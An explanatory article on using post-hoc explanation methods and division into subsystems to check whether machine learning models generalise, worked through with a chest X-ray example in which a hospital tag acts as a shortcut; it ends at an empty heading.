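# Using explanations and division into subsystems to check whether an AI system generalises to unseen data

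## Why does a good test score not show that a system will work on new data?

In machine learning, engineers build a computer program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To build a program that recognises pneumonia in chest X-rays, they collect images that doctors have already labelled and set some aside as the test set. On the remaining images, the training set, they run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the labels. Nobody wrote the rule that the resulting trained model follows, and in a large neural network (a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units) nobody can easily read the rule off the numbers. Engineers therefore judge the model mostly by its results, counting the mistakes it makes on the test set.

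Generalisation means good performance on inputs that played no part in training, and a test set measures one kind of it. Engineers usually make the test set by splitting their collection at random, so in medical imaging, for example, the test images come from the same hospitals, machines and years as the training images. Such inputs are in-distribution, where "distribution" means the source and conditions that determine which inputs turn up and how often. Images from another hospital or a newer scanner are out-of-distribution, and this change is called a distribution shift. Most models encounter some shift once people start using them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) state the assumption behind the usual procedure, which is that a test score carries over to new data if the test set reflects the data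 the model will encounter elsewhere.

### What the score guarantees

Within its own distribution the guarantee is solid, and the mathematics is short. Fix a trained model. Let $\mu$ be its true error rate on the source of the data and $\hat\mu$ the error rate measured on $n$ test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, bounds the chance that the two lie far apart:

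$$\Pr\big(|\hat\mu-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$. For 1,000 test cases this is 0.043, so the measured error rate is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true one, at 95% confidence. With 100,000 cases the margin shrinks to 0.4 points. The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or inner workings, so it can be used even for networks that nobody understands.

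*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the guarantee for test sets from Hoeffding's inequality. The guarantee holds only if the test cases are independent draws from one distribution and separate from the training data. Independence is easy to break by accident. One of the hospital collections that Zech and colleagues used held 112,120 X-rays from only 30,805 patients, so they assigned whole patients, not single images, to the training or the test set. The scores from cross-validation, in which engineers cut the data into several folds and test on each in turn, also depend on one another, because the training sets overlap. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) shows that adding folds then does not necessarily add evidence.

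Careful statistics can correct those problems, or at least widen the margin to allow for them, but cannot correct for a change in where the data comes from. If the model will run at a hospital that contributed no images, the inequality does not apply to its error rate there.

### A worked example

Suppose radiographers at one hospital clip a metal tag, marked A or B, to the frame of every chest X-ray. Tag A belongs to a ward where most patients have pneumonia, so the tag agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of the hospital's images. Other hospitals use the same tags for something unrelated, and there the tag agrees with the diagnosis in 50% of images. A classifier that looks only at the tag would be right 95% of the time at the first hospital but no better than a coin toss elsewhere.

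A test on 1,000 images from the home hospital would give an accuracy of about 95%, give or take 4.3 points. With 100,000 images, the margin would shrink to less than half a point. Both estimates are correct, but no test at the home hospital would reveal the fall to 50% at the other hospitals, however many images it used, because more home images only make the estimate of accuracy at the home hospital more precise.

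Comparing models by test score does not help either. A second classifier might examine the lungs and be right 90% of the time at every hospital. It would score lower than the tag reader on the home test, so an engineer who chooses by test score would reject it.

The tag is a shortcut, also known as a spurious signal, which is a cue that predicts the answer in the collected data but has no lasting connection with it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish shortcuts from overfitting, where a model fits peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on the test set. A model that relies on a shortcut still does well on the test set, because the same accidental pattern appears in both the training and test data. The invented numbers are extreme, but Zech and colleagues measured a milder drop in real X-rays, from 0.931 on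 new images from the two hospital systems that supplied the training data to 0.815 at a third, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The home data contain one trace of the problem, the 5% of images where the tag disagrees with the diagnosis. The tag reader gets all of these wrong. Sorting the test images by whether the tag matches the diagnosis would show 100% accuracy in one group and 0% in the other, but a tester would have to suspect the tag already to sort them that way.

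### Many rules behind one score

In the tag example, the bad rule produces fewer errors on data from the same source as the training data. Often, though, several rules fit the data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task perfectly: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A test set with the same layout cannot distinguish between the three. The network had learned to use position, and when the experimenters moved the objects, its performance dropped to random guessing. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, could not have learned this shortcut. The network's design therefore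 helped determine which of the equally well-fitting rules it learned.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this condition underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different models with about equally good test scores. Their simplest example is a standard model of epidemics rather than a neural network. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, $\beta=0.25$ with $D=20$ and $\beta=1.2$ with $D=1$ both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early weeks equally well. But the model predicts that about 48% of the population will be infected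 at once at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second.

Large networks with nearly equal test scores can also perform differently on new kinds of data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On the ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. The size of the effect depends on how the images are changed. When the experimenters changed the brightness instead, the copies differed by only about 0.3 points.

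A second experiment by the same group bears more directly on shortcuts. The group trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, again varying only the seeds. The versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task. The group also measured how closely each version's association of professions with women or men matched American employment statistics, and this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models with the same design and training data can therefore rely on a shortcut to different degrees, so an explanation of one may not hold for another.

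Engineers should also test a system on data from another period, region or device, where such data exist. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, place these tests one level above tests on a random split. Engineers often skip them. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that developers of X-ray models frequently test only on the population that supplied the training data. But an external test has the same kind of limit as an internal one, because it covers only the hospitals that took part and can't include a scanner introduced next year.

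### Asking which cue the model uses

In the early 1900s a horse named Hans became famous in Germany for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture changed slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not. "Clever Hans" is now a name for models that are right for the wrong reason, as in the title of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019).

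Someone who knows the cue can work out where performance will collapse, including in settings that nobody has tried. Hans, for example, would have failed if the question had been played from a recording in an empty stable. This is the first of two ideas for finding failures before they occur: ask which cues a finished model uses, and judge whether those cues will hold elsewhere. The inference needs an explanation showing that the model reads the tag, and a person who knows that other hospitals use the tags differently. With both, one can predict the fall to 50% without testing any images from other hospitals. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defends a general version of this idea. Two models can behave identically while one computes something sound and the other follows a brittle rule of thumb, so studying the mechanism could reveal differences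 that don't appear in the scores. Lee, Liu and colleagues add that claims about the mechanism must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they think many current ones fall short.

Some models need no separate explanation. Anyone who reads a checklist that adds points for fever, cough and age sees the actual rule. For large networks, engineers mostly depend on post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's decisions that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a map of the pixels that most affected the answer. Because the account is separate from the model, it can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and convincing but still not match the computation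 that produced the answer.

When an explanation yields predictions of its own, one approach in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) is to measure its faithfulness by counting how often those predictions disagree with the model's outputs over a chosen set of inputs. The result depends heavily on which inputs are chosen. For example, the explanation that the tag reader detects pneumonia itself is false, yet it correctly predicts the classifier's output for 95% of images from the home hospital. Its accuracy falls to 50% only on images from elsewhere. Checking an explanation on home data can therefore mislead in the same way as the home test score.

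Looking at the parts inside the network does not automatically avoid this problem. Lee and colleagues imagine a training text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A unit that becomes active for these people might track the profession or the sex, and no sentence from that text can show which. Other measures of faithfulness are indirect proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that different criteria can rank the same explanations differently.

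The second idea is to divide a large system into subsystems and ask which cues each one uses. A subsystem is a part of a larger system with its own inputs and outputs. The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues used several. For one hospital system, a text program converted the radiologists' reports into labels, and an image network filtered out the side views, classifying 187 of 190 test images correctly. Another network then looked for disease in the remaining frontal views. Asking which words the text program uses, or which image features the filtering network uses, is a smaller question than asking why the whole system called one patient ill. Engineers designed these subsystems and know where each begins and ends, but nobody designed such boundaries inside a single trained network. Researchers have to find its subsystems first, and they need evidence for each one they claim to have found.

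## What do post-hoc explanation methods compute, and what follows from the result?

The methods are easiest to compare on a model small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a network scores chest X-rays from two inputs. The tag $t$ is 1 if the image shows a hospital's metal tag and 0 if it doesn't. The opacity $o$ is 1 if the lungs show the kind of pale patch that pneumonia produces. The score is

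$$f(t,o)=2t+o+t\,o$$

and an alarm sounds when the score reaches 2.

| Tag | Opacity | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | yes |

The alarm sounds if and only if there is a tag, so the lungs can change the score but never the alarm. We can see this without an explanation method because the table lists every possible input. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the table would have over a million rows, and an X-ray has many thousands of pixels, so engineers have to work from samples when they study real networks. The case explained below is a patient with a tag and an opacity, who scores 4.

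### Scores for the parts of the input

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its share in the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input. If $t$ and $o$ can vary continuously, as the brightness of a pixel does, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}=2+o,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial o}=1+t$$

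which for this patient gives 3 for the tag and 2 for the opacity. A slope describes the effect of a tiny change at one point. If a network's output has levelled off because the network is already certain, the slope can be close to zero even for the feature that made it certain. Nor do the slopes divide up the score. Here they add up to 5, although the score is only 4, because both of them include the interaction $t\,o$.

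Sundararajan and colleagues (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with such problems. The engineer picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and accumulates the slopes on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

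Both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, starting from a baseline with no tag and no opacity. The tag therefore gets $\int_0^1(2+\alpha)\,d\alpha=2.5$ and the opacity gets $\int_0^1(1+\alpha)\,d\alpha=1.5$. These attributions do add up to 4, the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. This property is called completeness.

Shapley values reach the same numbers by another route. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Add the features one at a time, note how much the score rises when each one joins, and average over all possible orders. If the tag joins first, it raises the score from 0 to 2. If it joins after the opacity, it raises the score from 1 to 4. The average of 2 and 3 is 2.5, and the same sum for the opacity gives 1.5. For $d$ features the formula is

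$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The two methods agree here because the inputs interact only by multiplication, and in real networks they usually differ.

A network that expects a whole image cannot run on half of one, so somebody has to decide what it means for a feature to be missing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies Shapley values to models. In practice, SHAP fills in the missing features from data and averages the model's outputs. Evaluating every subset of features takes too long, so engineers estimate the Shapley values, for instance by sampling subsets or fitting a weighted regression. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes these and other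 strategies.

How SHAP fills in missing features matters a great deal for shortcuts. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) describes two versions. Observational SHAP draws the missing features from cases that share the known ones. Interventional SHAP draws them from the whole population. Suppose half the patients at the home hospital have an opacity and exactly those patients carry a tag, so the average score is 2. For the patient who scores 4, observational SHAP gives the tag and the opacity 1 each, while interventional SHAP gives the tag 1.25 and the opacity 0.75.

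A sound network with the score $4o$ does not use the tag, but at the home hospital its scores are identical to those of $f$. Observational SHAP again gives 1 and 1, so the tag gets half the credit despite being unused. Interventional SHAP correctly gives 0 to the tag and 2 to the opacity. It can distinguish the two networks only because it runs them on tagged images with clear lungs, which the home hospital does not have. An explanation computed only from a model's behaviour on home data can't distinguish models that agree on that data. According to Günther and colleagues, engineers mainly use the interventional version, though they do so because it is easier to estimate.

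LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple stand-in to the model. It hides parts of the input at random, runs the model on the altered copies, and fits a linear regression to the scores, usually with more weight on copies that resemble the original. If all four combinations of tag and opacity count equally, the regression is

$$-0.25+2.5\,t+1.5\,o$$

and it misses each true score by 0.25. As the weight concentrates around the original patient, the coefficients move towards 3 and 2, which are the gradients. So the tag's importance depends on how wide a neighbourhood the engineer chose. Nobody has settled which neighbourhood is best, as Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, point out.

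Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. Each unit passes its share of the score, its relevance $R_j$, to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to unit $j$. The relevance assigned to each input can depend on how the network is wired. For inputs of 0 or 1, the product $t\,o$ equals the smaller of the two inputs, and a network can compute that in more than one way. One network might compute $3t+o-\max(0,t-o)$ and another $2t+2o-\max(0,o-t)$. They give the same score for every input. For the patient with both tag and opacity, the last term is zero in both networks, so relevance propagation assigns 3 to the tag and 1 to the opacity in the first network, but 2 to each in the second.

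*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists relevance propagation among the methods that lack implementation invariance, the property that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Differences in attribution between such networks may be useful to someone studying their inner workings, but they are a distraction for someone who wants to know how a model will behave at another hospital, because the networks always behave alike.

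### Concepts, training examples and internal parts

A map of important pixels shows where something matters but not what it is. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, starts from a concept that a person chooses. The engineer collects images that show the concept and images that don't, feeds both sets through the network, and records the activity in one layer. A linear classifier then separates the two sets of activity patterns, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary, $v_C$, represents the concept. The sensitivity of the output to the concept for an image $x$ is the slope in that direction,

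$$S_C(x)=\nabla h(z(x))\cdot v_C$$

where $z(x)$ is the layer's activity and $h$ is the rest of the network. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which $S_C$ is positive.

The TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the output, regardless of the size of the increase. Suppose one layer of the example network holds $t$ and $o$ as two separate numbers. The slope in the tag direction is $2+o$, which is positive for every image, so the tag scores 100%. The slope in the opacity direction is $1+t$, which is also positive for every image, so the opacity scores 100% too, although it never affects the alarm.

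The choice of example images can also mislead. If all the tagged examples come from ill patients and all the untagged ones from healthy patients, the boundary separates images with both a tag and an opacity from images with neither, so the supposed tag direction is half opacity. The sound network $4o$ then gets a score of 100% for the tag. To avoid this, the engineer needs tagged images of healthy lungs and untagged images of ill ones, which at some hospitals means editing images.

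Training point ranking looks for the origin of a decision in the training data. The obvious way to measure the influence of an example is to retrain the model without it, but nobody can afford to do that for a hundred thousand examples. Influence functions estimate the result instead. If training on $n$ examples ended with the parameters $\hat\theta$, then removing the example $z$ changes the loss $L$ (the size of the error) on a new case $z'$ by about

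$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum, and for large networks engineers can only approximate $H$.

The simplest tag reader scores a tagged patient by the share of tagged training patients who were ill, say 950 out of 1,000. Removing one ill patient lowers the score from 0.95 by about 0.00005. Removing one of the 50 healthy patients raises it by about 0.00095, nineteen times as much, and removing an untagged patient changes nothing. Ranking the training patients by the size of their influence therefore puts the 50 tagged healthy patients first, the 950 tagged ill ones next, and the untagged ones last. This strongly hints that the model relies on the tag, but a person still has to look through the images and notice what the influential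 ones have in common.

Ablation means disabling part of a model to see how its output changes. Let the example network have three internal units, which compute $2t$, $o$ and $t\,o$, and let the output be their sum. Disabling only the $2t$ unit lowers the patient's score from 4 to 2, and disabling only the $t\,o$ unit lowers it to 3. The alarm still sounds in both cases, so an engineer who tests one unit at a time would conclude that neither is needed for the alarm. Disabling both lowers the score to 1 and silences the alarm, because the tag affects the score through both units. The engineer also has to choose what value a disabled unit outputs. If half of all patients are tagged and the engineer sets the $2t$ unit to its average of 1 instead of 0, the score falls only to 3.

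### From an explanation to a tested prediction

All of these numbers describe cases that the engineer already has. Getting from them to data that nobody has tested takes four steps:

1. Explain known cases. For the patient who scores 4, the tag gets 2.5 and the opacity gets 1.5.
2. Form a claim about the cue. The network relies heavily on the tag.
3. Derive a prediction for changed inputs. If someone paints the tag out of the image, the score will fall below 2 and the alarm will stop.
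4. Test the prediction. On the edited image the score is 1, and the alarm is silent.

Another hospital uses no tags, so the claim implies that the network will miss ill patients there. It also implies that the network will raise a false alarm for a healthy patient with a tag, and the score for that input is indeed 2.

The attribution revealed the shortcut but not the size of its effect. Subtracting 2.5 from 4 gives 1.5, but the true score without the tag is 1. The 2.5 is the average of the tag's effect with an opacity (3) and without one (2), so it matches neither case. Both 1.5 and 1 fall below the alarm threshold, so the subtraction still correctly predicts no alarm. If the threshold were 1.2, the subtraction would predict an alarm, but the model would miss the patient.

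A recent experiment suggests that treating a bright patch over a tag as proof, and stopping after the second step, can go badly wrong. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, some of which carried a translucent watermark. In one version of the data, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it worked as a shortcut. In another it was on half of each, and in a third there were no watermarks. A score of 0.5 again means guesswork. The networks trained with the shortcut scored 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 once the watermark no longer went with the animal. Networks trained on the evenly spread watermarks scored 0.89 on both.

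The test on changed data showed which networks relied on the watermark, but the attributions did not. Five methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of relevance propagation, highlighted the watermark in all the networks, even those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to the marked area, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

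Some of that highlighting may well be faithful, because the watermark did affect the networks trained without it. They scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on the images where most dogs had a watermark. But a watermark that disrupts a network's predictions has different consequences on new data from one that the network uses as a shortcut. Anyone who relied on the maps alone would have concluded that all three sets of networks had the same fault.

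### What an attribution leaves open

Consider a second network with the score

$$g(t,o)=4t+3o-3\,t\,o$$

The network $g$ gives 0 for neither cue, 4 for the tag alone, 3 for the opacity alone, and 4 for both. For the patient with both, Shapley values and integrated gradients from a zero baseline again give 2.5 to the tag and 1.5 to the opacity, so $f$ and $g$ have the same score and the same explanation. Yet without the tag, $g$ still scores 3, which is enough to sound the alarm. At the hospital without tags, the alarm therefore sounds for the ill patient under $g$ but not under $f$.

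The reason is that a SHAP explanation with $d$ features supplies only $d$ equations, as Günther and colleagues note, while the behaviour it summarises involves $2^d-1$ unknown averages. With two features, there are two equations for three unknowns, and the quantity left undetermined here is the one the hospital needs. With 20 features, there are 20 equations and more than a million unknowns.

Günther and colleagues go on to ask what an explanation contributes when all that is known in advance is that the model belongs to some class of functions $\mathcal F$. Seeing the model's output for an input $x_0$ rules out every function that gives a different output there. Seeing the explanation also rules out every function that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions are then less complex as a group, where complexity means the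 ability to fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big]$$

The $x_i$ are random inputs, and each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If this value (the Rademacher complexity) doesn't fall, the remaining functions can fit arbitrary patterns as well as before.

For gradients, and the class of all differentiable functions with values between −1 and 1, the ability to fit random labels doesn't fall at all. We can start with the function that fits the random labels best and bend it in a tiny region around $x_0$ until its slope there matches the explanation. This doesn't change its values at the sampled inputs, so it fits the labels just as well. The same holds for SHAP on decision trees of unlimited depth, which is more surprising because SHAP draws on the whole population. A deep enough tree can fit the sampled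 points in very small regions and use the rest of the space to produce the required SHAP values.

Günther and colleagues describe two ways to make explanations informative. The first is to know that the function is simple. Gradients become informative if the function's slopes have a known upper limit and cannot change faster than a known rate, and SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth. The second is to guarantee that explanations vary only slowly within a stated distance of $x_0$. For functions with bounded slopes, a gradient with this guarantee is informative. The guarantee would help with small changes to an image, but an X-ray from another hospital's scanner probably lies far outside any distance that an engineer could certify.

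Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, because training favours some rules over others, and the theorem does not apply to a network whose output has been shown to change slowly. But whoever relies on the explanation still needs a proof of this, and few vendors of X-ray software supply one. "Informative" is also a weak criterion. SHAP explanations meet it for functions on a known grid of cells, much like the table of four scores, yet $f$ and $g$ show how much they can leave open even there.

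*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a narrower family of methods, those that are linear as well as complete. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The paper proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

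The difficulty arises even with a single feature, such as the tag's brightness, which runs from 0 to 1. By completeness, the tag's attribution must equal the score at brightness 1 minus the score at brightness 0, whatever happens in between. The tag therefore gets an attribution of 1 if the score rises steadily from 0 to 1, and also if the score rises from 0 to 2 and then falls to 1. Dimming the tag slightly from full brightness would lower the score in the first case and raise it in the second. The theorem shows that attributions can mislead, but it doesn't show that they do so for a typical network. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can do better than many elaborate attribution methods. This puts more of the effort into the fourth step of the check.

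Shortcuts create a further difficulty because they accompany the real cue in the collected data. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a linear function of another. They argue that ranking such a pair amounts to a coin flip. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers. Software has verified its 305 formal theorems, but can't confirm that the definitions fit practice. The claim does match what one would expect when a tag always accompanies an opacity, since a retrained network may use the other cue. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over several trained models. This should give a steadier ranking, but the average might not describe any of those models, including the one a hospital runs.

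Post-hoc explanation methods also differ in what they compute. Camburu and colleagues separate additive explanations, which divide the output among the features, from selective ones, which name a small set of features that is enough to produce the output. Their example is a program that scores film reviews, returning 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". A review that contains both "nice" and "very good" gets 0.9. The selective explanation is "very" and "good", the words that triggered the rule. The additive explanation, which uses Shapley values, gives 0.417 to "good", 0.367 to "nice" and only 0.116 to "very". "Nice" did not affect this result, but it gets credit because Shapley values average over cases where other words are missing, and in some of those cases it would have changed the score.

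The selective question is more useful for the X-ray networks, because a full list of the sufficient sets distinguishes $f$ from $g$ even though their Shapley values are identical. In $f$, the tag alone is enough to trigger the alarm but the opacity alone is not, whereas in $g$ either is enough. But existing selective methods do not reliably produce such a list. Camburu and colleagues tested three explainers on a network that selects some words of a review and then predicts from those words alone. They removed the reviews in which the selection itself might carry hidden information, so the unselected words in the remaining reviews were certain to contribute nothing. The explainers still sometimes ranked one of these words as the most important. LIME and SHAP, which are both additive, usually made fewer of these mistakes than the selective method tested.

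### When the explainer has an interest

So far we have assumed that the person choosing the baseline, the neighbourhood and the method wants to find the truth. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such settings cooperative; debugging a model is a typical case. They contrast them with adversarial settings, such as a bank explaining to a customer why it refused a loan. The bank has no reason to help the customer contest the decision. Many explanations fit the same decision, so the bank can pick one that suits its interests, and the customer will probably not notice.

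This is easy to do with the X-ray network. A vendor who wants to hide the shortcut can compute integrated gradients from a different baseline, a tagged image with clear lungs, and argue that it represents a typical healthy patient on the ward. The tag is then the same at both ends of the path, so it gets an attribution of 0, while the opacity gets 2. The network appears to judge by the lungs alone, although the vendor has applied the formula correctly. The theorems that single out integrated gradients don't prevent this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each theorem fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions.

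Sheh and Monteath (2018) argue in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that infinitely many explanations fit one decision, just as infinitely many curves pass through one point. In general, only probing the system can show where a post-hoc explanation departs from it, which limits how far the explanation can predict decisions beyond the cases already seen. Bordt and colleagues add that outsiders can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually do better to test the decisions directly. A hospital that distrusts a vendor should therefore ask to run edited images through the network rather than settle for heat maps.

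### Two defences of post-hoc explanation

Philosophers and other researchers have defended these methods against such criticism. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that the explanations are approximate but replies that science works well with approximations. A physicist's simplified model is useful even though parts of it are false, as long as everyone knows which parts. Oh calls this bounded factivity, meaning truth within stated limits. On this view, an explanation should supply hypotheses that researchers then test by other means.

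His main case is a study of pancreas tissue in type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. Beta cells produce insulin and have long dominated thinking about the disease, but the study's best network relied more on other cell types and on nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from fat cells to the islets (the clusters of hormone-producing cells). After adjusting for age, sex and body mass, they found that the islets were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes.

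This answers the complaint that approximate explanations are worthless, but it doesn't answer Günther or Bilodeau. It also falls short as a check on a model, because the measurements confirmed a claim about pancreases, not that the network used the distance to fat cells. Similarly, someone could take an explanation that points to the lungs, confirm that opacities accompany pneumonia, and still not learn that the alarm depends on the tag. Oh acknowledges this limit. He is concerned with explanations as a way to learn about nature, and he admits that he gives no measurable criteria for where the bounds should lie. Someone checking a model can still treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it, but the test has to be on the model rather than the tissue.

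*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends these methods on more practical grounds. It responds to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful one would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without replicating a model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people still rely on them.

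The example network suggests another reply to Rudin. "The alarm sounds when there is a tag" is faithful to every alarm the network will ever give, and it is much simpler than the formula for the score. Her conclusion still holds in an odd way, because a hospital that knew this would not need the network.

The evidence that Hatherley and colleagues cite is about people working with models. In one study, radiologists using an AI system found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when it came with maps of the important regions than when it didn't. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. No theorem about function classes is evidence against these real benefits. But they depend on a doctor who can judge each image independently, and they are little evidence that explanations would reveal a fault nobody is looking for. Hatherley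 and colleagues concede that explanations may not reliably detect spurious correlations.

Another of their studies is more relevant to the check. Wang and Yin found in 2021 that explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Making such predictions is the third step of the check, and experimenters can measure how well people do it. For $f$, a doctor with this skill would predict that painting out the tag stops the alarm. Given only the attributions of 2.5 and 1.5, the same doctor would wrongly predict the same for $g$.

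## Which failures to generalise have explanations exposed?

The best-known case is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin described it in 2016 in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, the paper that introduced LIME. They planted the flaw themselves, by picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. LIME therefore did not uncover an unknown fault, although Biecek and Samek present the case that way, and it is often told like that. Ribeiro and colleagues then asked 27 graduate students what the classifier might be relying on. Twelve mentioned snow before they saw LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards, so people can read such an explanation when the cue is large and simple.

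Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a horse classifier with a flaw that nobody had planted. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its training collection, a standard set of photographs, carried a copyright tag near the edge. For those pictures, the heat map highlighted the tag rather than the horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing images. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag into a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse.

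Someone who looks through heat maps one at a time could easily miss a cue that appears in one picture out of a hundred. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore devised spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts a large number of heat maps into groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the steps:

1. Compute a heat map $h_i$ for every image, and usually shrink it.
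2. Link each heat map to its nearest neighbours. Give each link a weight that falls with distance, $s_{ij}=\exp(-\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, and set all other weights to 0.
3. Form the matrix $L=I-D^{-1}S$, where $S$ holds the weights and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums. Take the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. The $i$-th entries of these vectors are the $k$ new coordinates of image $i$.
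4. Plot or cluster the images by these coordinates, look at each cluster, and decide what its images have in common.

The third step works because, if the heat maps form two groups with no links between them, $L$ has two eigenvalues of 0 whose eigenvectors are constant within each group. All the images in a group therefore land on the same point. Real groups have a few weak links between them, so they appear as clouds instead of points. SpRAy separated the pictures that the horse classifier recognised by a horse and rider from those that the classifier recognised by the copyright tag. A person still has to do the fourth step and notice that the tag has nothing to do with horses.

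### Hospital images

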